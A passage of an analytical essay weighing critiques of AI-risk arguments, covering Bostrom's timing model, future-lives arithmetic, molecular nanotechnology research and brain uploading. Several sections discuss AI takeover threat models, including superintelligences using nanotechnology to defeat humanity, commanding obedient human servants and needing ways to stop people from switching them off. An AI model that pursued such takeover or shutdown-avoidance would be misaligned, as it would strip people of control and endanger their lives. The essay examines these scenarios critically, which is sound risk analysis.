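If immortality is a fantasy, some of these benefits are too, but the risks are unchanged. Ridiculing the belief in immortality therefore gives no reason to doubt that AI could kill people.

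In fact, disbelief in immortality tends to make the case for caution stronger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is roughly 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, then launching it raises average life expectancy whenever

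(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below about 97%. Bostrom leaves uploading out, and says that including it could make lives vastly longer still.

A higher average isn't necessarily a good bet, since the model favours a launch even at a 96% risk that everyone dies at once. Later in the paper, Bostrom adds complications, including the chance to make AI safer by waiting. The best delay is then no more than a few years for most of the starting risks he considers. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who worries about AI risk, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and was considering his own chances of being killed in an AI catastrophe before he reached 65.

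In the simple model, the argument for hurrying depends heavily on radical life extension. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest risk of death at which a launch still lengthens lives on average drops from 97% to 33%. If it would add no years, any risk of death would shorten lives on average, and only a better quality of life could compensate. So people who dismiss radical life extension should be less willing than Bostrom to accept the risk of launching superintelligence.

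Anyone who thinks advanced nanotechnology is impossible can similarly drop one reason for building superintelligence quickly. Bostrom warned in his earlier paper that people might use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and said that a superintelligence could protect us from this if it came first. This was partly why he favoured building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

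### Galaxies and simulated worlds

Galactic expansion belongs with these beliefs for two fairly simple reasons, though Cegłowski said he had never understood why it does. First, space contains nearly all matter and energy, so an AI with almost any open-ended goal could use those resources. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser converts the Earth first and "then increasing portions of space". Second, extinction would be morally worse if people or their descendants could otherwise have settled other galaxies, because it would prevent an enormous number of lives.

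Neither reason makes the danger depend on expansion into space. In Cegłowski's own story about the robot comedian, the robot builds its spaceships only after everyone on Earth has died laughing. They would have died even if interstellar travel were impossible.

The core case has even less to do with the simulation hypothesis. Cegłowski thinks people who expect powerful AI are likely to accept the hypothesis, but his reasoning assumes that "sentient artificial life is possible", which the core case doesn't require. A chess program can beat us without feeling anything, and an AI could presumably do the same with higher stakes. Gray similarly says that the mystery of consciousness seems separate from the mystery of problem-solving.

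The reasoning also assumes that somebody runs the simulations. In Cegłowski's version, historians run them, and a university ethics board won't let them switch off a simulation that contains conscious people, so historians and ethics boards must have survived. A hostile AI might run simulations too, but we can't infer how many from an argument about what human historians would do.

Gray accepts the case for AI risk but finds the simulation hypothesis "deeply questionable", so a person can hold the first belief without the second. He says that our universe seems to have had a beginning and that its space and time look continuous or nearly so, which would make it very hard to simulate on a computer inside a universe like ours. He would take the idea more seriously if we lived in something like *Minecraft*, a video game whose world is made of large blocks. He also says that the simulation hypothesis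 isn't a good argument for or against working on AI safety.

### Trillions of future lives

One add-on belief, that an astronomical number of future lives is at stake, does affect some of the arguments. Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines all the happiness in one life as a teardrop of joy. The tears from all the lives the future could contain would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and Bostrom concludes that we had better make sure they really are tears of joy.

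The number behind this passage depends heavily on beliefs that critics find strange. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, the matter and energy we could reach by colonising space would support at least 10^85 computer operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives. To get this number, we have to assume that our descendants can spread through space and a computer can run a human mind. We also have to assume that lives inside a computer matter morally.

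Under the heading "Grandiosity", Cegłowski objects that "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" are the hallmark of AI alarmism, and he calls multiplying them a parlour trick that can convince you to do weird things. By this reasoning, he says, if trillions of future beings are at stake, then poverty, war and malaria hardly matter, and it isn't rational to work on anything except AI. He compares this to communism, under which people had to accept shortages because the authorities were busy fixing the world and ordinary life would get better once they had finished.

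A critic can't avoid the enormous numbers just by rejecting uploading and space travel. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes an estimate by Bostrom that leaves out both and still reaches 10^16 lives. A population of one billion, with each person living for a century, would reach that total in a billion years. On this estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

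Thorstad argues that calculations of this kind inflate the value of reducing existential risk. The estimate of 10^16, for example, could do so because it counts a billion years in full, although people who survived AI might die out from some other cause a few centuries later.

The multiplication is also impractical, because nobody can measure a change in risk of one in a hundred million. A project that might make humanity that much safer might just as easily make it that much less safe. If the first possibility counts as a hundred million lives saved, the second counts as a hundred million lost, so the calculation doesn't help anyone decide whether to go ahead. Cegłowski is right to distrust anyone who claims to know the answer.

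Gray's reply answers a different worry, that it would be a suspicious coincidence for us to live at such an important time. He agrees that we should start out doubting that we do, but says that important times have happened before, such as the invention of agriculture, and that enough evidence could convince us that we are living in another.

A better reply is that the core case doesn't need the trillions. About eight billion people are alive now, and if AI killed all of them, it would be the worst thing ever to happen, even if nobody would otherwise have been born afterwards. A 1% chance of that is as bad, on average, as the certain deaths of 80 million people. Proponents' probabilities aren't tiny either. Carlsmith's original estimate for an existential catastrophe was about 5%, and MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without aggressive government action.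 These estimates may be far too high, but then the mistake is in the estimates, not in multiplying by an astronomical number.

This reply fails if the risk is tiny. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a billion, the expected loss among people alive today is eight lives, and there are obviously better things to work on. AI risk could then be a priority only because of future lives, and Cegłowski's objection would apply in full.

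Whether people count future lives also affects how long they think we should wait, even when they agree that the risk is large. A very long delay can be worthwhile if we count everyone who might ever live, as long as it makes survival more likely. But if we count only people alive today, a long delay means that most of them die of other causes before superintelligence could help them. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that counting only people alive today favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within a century.

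But that reason for speed again depends on AI greatly extending people's lives. Someone who rejects every belief in Cegłowski's basket can't use trillions of future minds to justify waiting for centuries, or a 1,400-year life to justify hurrying. They still have to decide how likely AI is to kill the people alive now.

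## Could molecular nanotechnology be built, and could AI get there?

Nanomachines could be an AI's quickest way to defeat us only if physics allows them and an AI could develop them within a few years, starting from today's laboratories.

### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler set out molecular nanotechnology in a 1991 thesis and in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He wanted to shrink a factory, with its belts, gears and robot arms, until the arms could handle single molecules. Such a nanofactory could build many things, including another nanofactory. If each one copied itself every day, one nanofactory would become about a trillion in forty days (2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12). The proposal depends on this copying because one nanofactory is far too small to make much by itself.

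The basic operation in such a factory is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive fragment on the end of a tool and presses it against a chosen spot, so the fragment's position determines which bond forms. Chemists normally mix reactive substances in a liquid or gas and let the molecules collide at random. Most of the early theoretical work was about diamond, because few other materials are stiff enough for such tiny machine parts.

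*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, explains one of these reactions. The tool is a cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at its corners. The germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms called a dimer. The machine lowers the tool until the dimer also bonds to the diamond surface, then pulls the tool away, which should leave the dimer behind. The tool can't release the dimer by opening a grip, because at this scale only chemical bonds hold the two together. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

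Simulations suggest that the dimer will attach easily. Bonding to the surface releases about 3 electronvolts (eV), more than 100 times the random heat energy of an atom at room temperature (about 0.025 eV). Pulling the tool off again takes about 5 eV, which the machine can supply by force. But pulling may tear the dimer back off the diamond, because that takes about 1 eV less than leaving it there. When the researchers simulated the motion of the atoms, a version of the tool with silicon corners never left its dimer behind. The germanium tool did so one time in five, which the researchers thought was enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing.

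A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool released the dimer every time. titotal doubted that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but didn't claim to know enough about such simulations to judge. In the original simulations, two loaded tools would also fuse if their dimers met, and a tool could tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbour, so a factory with huge numbers of tools would have to keep them apart.

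### Smalley and Jones

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had already argued that problems like these would prevent Drexler's proposal from working. The two men published an exchange in 2003. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, summarises Smalley's two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem was that a reaction involves too many atoms for a machine to control them all at once. The "sticky fingers" problem was that a tool couldn't reliably release a reactive fragment at its destination. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. A tool would position a group of atoms already bonded to it, and the tool's shape and restricted movement would favour the intended reaction.

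The simulated germanium tool shows that Smalley was right to worry about sticky fingers. But the tool still lets go one time in five, so it isn't evidence that a law of nature prevents release. Smalley needed something like such a law to show that molecular manufacturing was impossible.

Richard Jones, a British physicist, made a different criticism in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, heat makes everything jiggle constantly, which is called Brownian motion. Living cells take advantage of this. Their components fold and assemble themselves, drifting about until they bump into the right partner. Jones accepted that nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them, but he argued that the physics at this scale suits floppy, self-assembling machines, not rigid gears.

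Jones's argument is awkward for proponents of Drexler's machines. A commenter called Muireall pointed out under titotal's essay that the supposed advantage of diamond machinery is that it's stiff enough to work the same way every time. Without this stiffness, each step can fail, so the system needs extra machinery for repair and recycling. It then starts to look a lot like biology, and may be no easier to design.

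### Ten months on diamond

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build Drexler's factory. Their plan had four stages: demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures under program control, run many such operations in parallel, and build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. But nearly everyone involved was a theorist, and as far as titotal could find, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational.

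Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had joined after a 2004 debate in which he called even the basic dimer reaction "practically near-impossible". He asked how a researcher would locate one tool with another, which the proposed sequence of reactions required. He also knew from his own work with carbon molecules how often a molecule sticks permanently to the microscope tip and ruins the experiment.

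Moriarty's team began work in 2008. Theorists had spent years calculating the best tool for putting carbon on diamond, but after ten months the team had only a few poorly resolved images of the diamond surface, and they soon switched to silicon. Moriarty told titotal that the problem was mostly practical. A silicon surface is easy to clean and flatten by heating it, and researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to take the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

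On silicon, the team flipped a tiny mechanical switch with a tip, but this didn't involve building anything. titotal concluded that the Collaboration hadn't completed its first stage, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off, writing that marauding swarms of nanobots "won't be with us anytime soon".

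Other kinds of nanoscience had done much better. IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials with xenon atoms, and chemists built "nanocars" with axles and ball-shaped wheels, though these moved at only 300 nanometres an hour, or less than 3 millimetres a year. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the inventors of molecular machines. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up, moves and drops a cargo molecule in response to changes in acidity. DNA nanotechnology looked the most promising to titotal. Researchers can design DNA strands that fold into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot against tumours in mice. Several of these successes come from self-assembly and ordinary chemistry, as Jones would have expected.

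### Carbon on silicon

titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead" in 2023, partly because journals had hardly mentioned it since 2013. But some of the researchers had moved to a company. According to an insider's blog post, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), they had stopped submitting journal articles and were filing a great many patent applications. Another post on the same site, *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, traces the company back to Nanofactory Corporation, which existed by 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. The firm later received $40 million from the Canadian government, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*. The official purpose of its project was to make passports and banknotes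 harder to forge.

The company has since published results that titotal and Moriarty couldn't have known about, using a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. This microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface while measuring a tiny electric current. Researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and those atoms can change during an experiment. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement by moving a silicon chip with a flat, clean end over a surface of tall, upright molecules. Each molecule produces an image of the chip above it and can also react with the chip. The researchers can then move the chip over a fresh molecule to inspect the result, which largely answers Moriarty's question about how to find one tool with another.

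The molecules have three legs, a rigid body and a reactive pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by a protective iodine atom. The body is a cage of adamantane, the simplest of what chemists call diamondoids, with germanium in place of one carbon. Barrera and colleagues used these molecules to remove single hydrogen atoms from the chip. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the hydrogen in place. As the chip and the molecule move closer, the barrier falls to zero and the hydrogen moves across without any voltage or heat. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

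A few months later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could also add pairs of carbon atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, knocked the iodine off a tool and lined the tool up with the site. With the voltage at zero, they brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and took an image after each step. A change in the image showed that the tool had reacted. As they pulled the two apart, the bond between germanium and carbon broke and the carbon pair settled across the prepared site. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%.

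Cowie and colleagues arranged nine carbon pairs in an X, and the pairs they placed stayed intact for days to weeks. They also added a second pair to one already in place, forming a chain of four carbon atoms. Their most complicated pattern, two such chains side by side, takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If the failures are independent, all four transfers should succeed about 70% of the time.

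These tools do sometimes behave as Smalley feared. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Because the results were so unpredictable, they could aim for a particular structure for only about five operations in a row. They then designed a different tool to remove silicon, with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

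*Mechanosynthesis* concludes that "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" have turned out to be design problems in these systems rather than fundamental barriers. A cryonics newsletter has an interest in this conclusion, since its readers hope that nanomachines will one day repair frozen brains, but the conclusion seems right. It's now hard to argue that placing reactive carbon mechanically is chemically impossible. However, the results come from preprints by one company's staff, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication as an open question.

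A nanofactory would need a success rate far above 93%. At 93%, a run of 100 operations would be flawless about once in 1,400 attempts. To have an even chance of completing a million operations without a mistake, a nanofactory would need a failure rate below one in a million, unless it could correct its mistakes. Blue and colleagues have made a small start on correction by finding and removing a stray silicon atom left by an earlier operation.

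Speed is an equally serious problem. A cube of diamond one micrometre across, roughly the size of a bacterium, contains about 176 billion atoms. Even a tool that placed a pair of carbon atoms every second would take about 2,800 years to build it. The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan therefore included a stage for running operations in parallel, but the Ottawa experiments still do them one at a time.

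They also take place in an ultra-high vacuum at 77 kelvin or colder. *Mechanosynthesis* points out that a machine doesn't have to operate where it was made, just as a computer chip doesn't have to stay in a clean room. That's a good answer for a medical device made in a factory but a poor one for Yudkowsky's bacteria, which are supposed to replicate in the open air. The bacteria would have to do their chemistry in the warm, wet conditions Jones described, or carry a working vacuum chamber inside them.

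All this makes titotal's estimate of 60 years less reliable than it seemed in 2023, because titotal was extrapolating from a field that had only appeared to stop. But the new results don't give a better estimate. The company took about 17 years to go from its early days to its first operations on single atoms, and that was on silicon, which is an easy surface to work on.

### "Covalently bonded" bacteria

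Yudkowsky had mostly stopped talking about diamond. In a November 2023 comment under titotal's essay, he said he now preferred to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic that there was no known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis.

titotal thought the new term was worse. A covalent bond is one in which atoms share electrons, and it's the commonest kind of bond in organic chemistry. Every bacterium is full of them, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the new machines from the old ones. It also makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to check, because nobody can look up a field of research under that name. titotal had a similar complaint about "diamondoid", which most chemists use for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons and nanotechnology enthusiasts use for almost anything stiff and strong, including sapphire.

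Yudkowsky's underlying idea is more sensible than his wording. The atoms along a protein chain are covalently bonded, but the folded chain keeps its shape mostly through much weaker forces, which he compares to static cling. This is one reason algae are much less tough than diamond, though both contain a lot of carbon. A machine with strong bonds in every direction might be tougher than any cell and able to rip cells apart. titotal accepted that "strictly covalently bonded" might be a defensible description.

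Chemists who joined the argument were divided. An organic chemist sided with titotal. A protein chemist thought the wording was wrong but liked a comparison of proteins to spaghetti, and several people with advanced training in chemistry said they had understood what Yudkowsky meant. Some of the discussion was about whether weak bonds are a disadvantage. Enzymes change shape as they grip a molecule, which helps them speed up its reactions, and weak bonds let parts come together and separate without breaking everything else. titotal's point about the bricklayer applies here too, because a bricklayer in gloves coated with superglue couldn't let go of the bricks. But chemists already use some small, entirely covalent molecules to speed up reactions, so flexibility isn't always necessary.

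By changing the term, Yudkowsky avoided defending diamond in particular, but he didn't offer a way to build the alternative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, suggested the phrase "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal much preferred this because its vagueness reflects how little anyone knows.

### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo also thought titotal's history was probably right but didn't address the main question. He agreed that human scientists may not build nanofactories in our lifetimes, but people who worry about AI want to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

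Kokotajlo and titotal gave their credences, meaning how probable they thought various claims were, in the comments under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*.

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Something self-copying and more impressive than existing microbes is possible, in some material | About 95% | Above 95% |
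| A million superintelligences could build something like a nanofactory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal mean slightly different things by the claim in the middle row. Kokotajlo requires something dramatically better than life and easy to program, while titotal requires only an improvement on bacteria and viruses, and says he has no idea how far such improvements could go. Kokotajlo also thought there was only about a 5% chance that a nanofactory would be made of diamond, because something merely good enough would be much easier to invent. He said he had made up his figure of 50%, and that titotal seemed to be doing the same. The numbers therefore deserve little weight, but even a severe critic of diamond machinery doesn't think nature has reached the limit with bacteria.

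Kokotajlo proposed a way to be more systematic. Humanity's research so far hasn't been enough, and we don't know how much more it would take, so we should spread our uncertainty over many orders of magnitude. As an illustration, he gave the first tenfold increase in research a 5% chance of being enough, the next tenfold increase 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. After k tenfold increases, the chance of success is

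P = 1 − 0.95^k

A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases, so P would be about 26%. Reaching Kokotajlo's own guess of 50% would take between 13 and 14 tenfold increases. The result also depends on what increases. If progress were limited by experiments, and superintelligences could do a million times as much thinking as people have done but only a hundred times as many experiments, then k would be 2 and P about 10%.

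### Thinking and experiments

titotal expected experiments to be the limiting factor, and described a dilemma. If an AI relies on people in laboratories, the research proceeds at a human pace. They have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. If the AI wants to do without people, it needs a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build first, and which would probably take more than a few years. An AI can practise Go by playing thousands of games a minute, but it can't speed up the delivery of a vacuum pump.

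Kokotajlo replied that people wouldn't have to limit the speed of the work if they only did physical tasks for the AI, and he thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most. But he was imagining a million superintelligences in charge of "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal asked whether anyone in this nation would alert the rest of the world, and said that if the AIs could control people well enough to prevent that, it was unclear why they would need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo said he hadn't assumed secrecy, and agreed that it would make the project harder.

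The head of a molecular nanotechnology company has argued in another online discussion that an AI couldn't use simulation to avoid laboratory experiments. In the most accurate methods, computation grows with about the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system multiplies the work by about 2^7, or 128. Faster methods exist, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine which reaction happens. The company head compares relying on thought alone to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which would still be a guess after a billion years of thinking.

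The Ottawa experiments are a useful test of this argument. For the tool to leave its carbon on silicon, the germanium–carbon bond has to break before the silicon–carbon bond does. Cowie and colleagues used similar small molecules to estimate the bond strengths at 5.200 eV for germanium–carbon and 5.139 eV for silicon–carbon. On these figures alone, the silicon–carbon bond should break slightly more easily, so the tool should usually keep its carbon. But in the experiments, the tool left its carbon on the silicon 93% of the time. A fuller simulation of the whole movement agreed with the experiments, but without them it would have been hard to know which calculation to trust.

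But calculation worked well when the difference was larger. Blue and colleagues calculated that the carbon–carbon bond formed by their redesigned tool, at 5.488 eV, was clearly stronger than the bond it replaced. They therefore expected the tool to remove silicon, and it never failed to do so. A superintelligence could look for designs in which the energy differences are too large for errors to matter, instead of having to predict every reaction.

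Yudkowsky has made a similar point about proteins. He says that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence was very unlikely to work out how proteins fold. He thought this was the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and he only claimed that an AI could solve special cases chosen to be easy. AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that a problem in molecular design is too hard for AI.

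AlphaFold is also evidence for the other side, because it learned from a public database of protein structures that scientists had worked out through decades of experiments, and which now holds hundreds of thousands of them. No such database exists for the parts of diamond machines or the reactions that would make them. The head of the nanotechnology company thinks an AI could eventually learn useful shortcuts for these reactions too, but only after years of laboratory work to supply the data. Proponents answer that a superintelligence might learn much more than we can from existing data, or persuade a laboratory to run the few most informative experiments.

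AI can already help with some of the laboratory work. Moriarty suggested using machine learning to sort microscope images, prepare tips and position atoms, and Blue and colleagues mention it as one way to classify the images they use to identify a tool's state. This would make experiments faster, but someone still has to grow the samples and cool the microscope, which takes time.

The research also stops mattering if it takes too long. Kokotajlo said that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more to develop, they would probably have better ways to take over the world. He also thought they might well develop it only after a takeover, and titotal replied that this scenario would have no bearing on whether nanotechnology could defeat us. Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of resources on extreme risks from advanced nanotechnology, agreed with titotal that the technology seems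 very hard. He expected it to arrive relatively late even if superintelligent AI was speeding up all research, although that might still be quite soon. An AI that had to wait for nanotechnology would need another way to keep people from switching it off.

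## Is uploading possible, and does AI risk depend on it?

Arguments about whether anyone could upload a mind to a computer tend to mix up three claims:

1. A computer could in principle do everything a particular brain does.
2. Somebody will manage to make such a copy in practice.
3. The copy would be conscious, and would be the same person as the original.

Someone could easily accept the claim about principle and reject the other two. A copy might be physically possible but need more measurements than anyone can take. A copy that convinced the original person's family might still have no experiences, or might be a new person with someone else's memories.

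### What Cegłowski grants

One of Cegłowski's premises in *Superintelligence* is that copying a brain is possible in principle. He thinks most people will easily accept this, unless they are very religious or agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that something extra happens in the brain at the quantum level. Later in the talk, under "Transhuman Voodoo", he mocks people who expect uploading to make them immortal.

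This is consistent if he is mocking the claims about practice and identity. The premise doesn't guarantee that someone will scan your brain before it decays or that the mind in the computer will be yours, and you need both to live forever as an upload. Cegłowski also has a reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious, since he says we understand consciousness so poorly that "we can't even frame scientific questions about it".

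Cegłowski has less reason to mock the practical claim, because in his version a superintelligence does the uploading. If brains are ordinary matter and a superintelligence exists, it would be far better than any human at working out how to copy a brain. It might still fail, but someone who has granted the premise needs to name the obstacle, and Cegłowski doesn't. Richard Jones, the physicist who criticised Drexler's rigid nanomachines, has named several obstacles to particular steps of the process.

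### Scan, reconstruct, model, run

Whole brain emulation is researchers' term for the technical part of uploading. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how it might work in a 2008 roadmap, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if you asked it about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

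Making an emulation takes four steps:

1. Scan: researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope.
2. Reconstruct: software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
3. Model: researchers choose equations for how the neurons respond and how their connections (synapses) change. They then adjust the equations to fit recordings of brain activity, which someone has to make while the animal is alive.
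4. Run: a computer runs the model, ideally with a robotic or virtual body, and researchers compare it with the real animal.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten maps | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | Not given | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
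| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Up to about a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients |

The newest complete map is of a male fruit fly. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, researchers published it on 3 September 2026, and it covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. The human sample is one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people have fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

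Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. But Asimov Press' optimistic essay *Building Brains on a Computer* expects new methods to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that the human checking alone would cost at least $7 billion. The essay also says it's plausible that its readers will live to see the first human brain running on a computer.

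Computers can already run very large brain models. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity would take ten hours to simulate. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than a real one has. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It combines data from large databases, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

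Lifelike behaviour isn't good evidence of a copy either. In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and a video of a virtual fly looking for banana and grooming itself spread widely. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay responding to the claim, explains that every 15 milliseconds a simplified model of the fly's brain sent commands such as "go forward" to a virtual body that other researchers had already trained to walk and groom. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

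*The digital sphinx*, a paper in the journal *eLife*, describes a model in which a worm's brain controls a fly's body. The combination is biologically absurd, but after training it also produced convincing behaviour. Even Carboncopies, a group that supports brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon was more careful in its technical post than in its announcement, and said there that the work didn't prove that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

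No one has yet emulated even a fly, and modelling may be the harder step. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to work out what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can do reliably.

### Jones and Hanson

Jones makes his case in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines. He counts a simulation as an upload if it predicts a person's behaviour accurately and would convince an observer that it had captured that person's identity. He admits that this skips some deep conceptual questions, so he isn't arguing about whether the copy would be the same person. He is confident that nobody alive when he wrote will be uploaded, but tentative about whether uploading is impossible in principle. He accepts that the brain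 is a computer, though very unlike the ones we build, and sees no need for new physics to explain it.

Jones expects researchers to map the wiring of a human brain eventually, perhaps within decades. But the brain they map will be dead, and the map won't show its electrical state or what its molecules were doing. MRI can scan a living brain, but its resolution of about a millimetre is too coarse to show the fibres that connect neurons. Enthusiasts who want to upload living people therefore propose nanobots that would read the brain from inside, which Jones thinks are much harder to build than they suppose. In a later book review on Soft Machines, *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, he still describes uploading as dependent on such machines. A destructive scan would avoid the need for nanobots, but only if the dead tissue preserves everything an upload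 needs.

Jones's more original argument is about how detailed a simulation of the brain would have to be. You can run an old phone's software on a different chip because engineers designed the old chip so that its logic doesn't depend on the exact position of its atoms. The brain wasn't designed that way, and processing information physically changes its synapses. Those changes depend on proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings, which is also how single-celled organisms process information without neurons. Jones concludes that the brain's basic unit of information processing is the molecule, and that a true copy would require simulating the brain's molecules, which is far beyond any computer we can foresee.

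Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a future society of emulated people, answers this in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He says that evolution also produces modular designs, such as organs, and that engineers already make chips that can rewire themselves. He adds that we can reproduce what bones and muscles do without copying every molecule in them. In Hanson's view, the brain processes signals, and any good signal processor has to protect its signals from most of the other physical activity inside it, so an emulator would only need to copy the signals and how each part transforms them. He gives the example of 200,000 people who hear with artificial ears.

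The artificial ears are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because they feed signals to a living brain that can learn to interpret them. They show that we can replace an input to the brain, but an upload would also have to contain a particular person's memories. His point about signals is much better, and Jones's own description of the brain supports it. Water molecules constantly bombard the brain's proteins. If a memory depended on the exact state of every molecule, the bombardment would destroy it almost at once, so anything we remember for years must survive a lot of molecular change. A wiring map may still not be enough, and Hanson himself says most people who believe in emulation expect to need chemical detail as well.

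The evidence from flies is mixed on whether a brain model has to include molecules. The brain model Eon used treats neurons very simply but correctly predicted which ones respond to certain sensations, so not every useful model needs that detail. But one commenter under the essay about Eon pointed out that about a microgram of LSD in the brain can completely change how it works. A model that left out one important chemical pathway might seem fine until that pathway mattered. Another commenter replied that LSD also has clear effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could catch that sort of mistake early.

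Jones's argument that uploading is impossible in principle is more speculative. He suggests that the random movement of the brain's molecules ultimately comes from quantum fluctuations, which might make a person's decisions unpredictable in a way no simulation could capture. But a copy doesn't have to make the same random choices as the original. If you could run the same morning of someone's life twice, she might order coffee once and tea the other time, and a copy that did either would still be faithful. A commenter on Jones's post argued that even if Jones is right about the physics, he has only shown that an upload needs a particular kind of hardware.

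So Jones gives good reasons to doubt that human engineers will upload anyone soon, but not to think that brains can't be copied. How soon a superintelligence could upload someone would depend partly on how many experiments on living neurons it needed.

### Would it be you?

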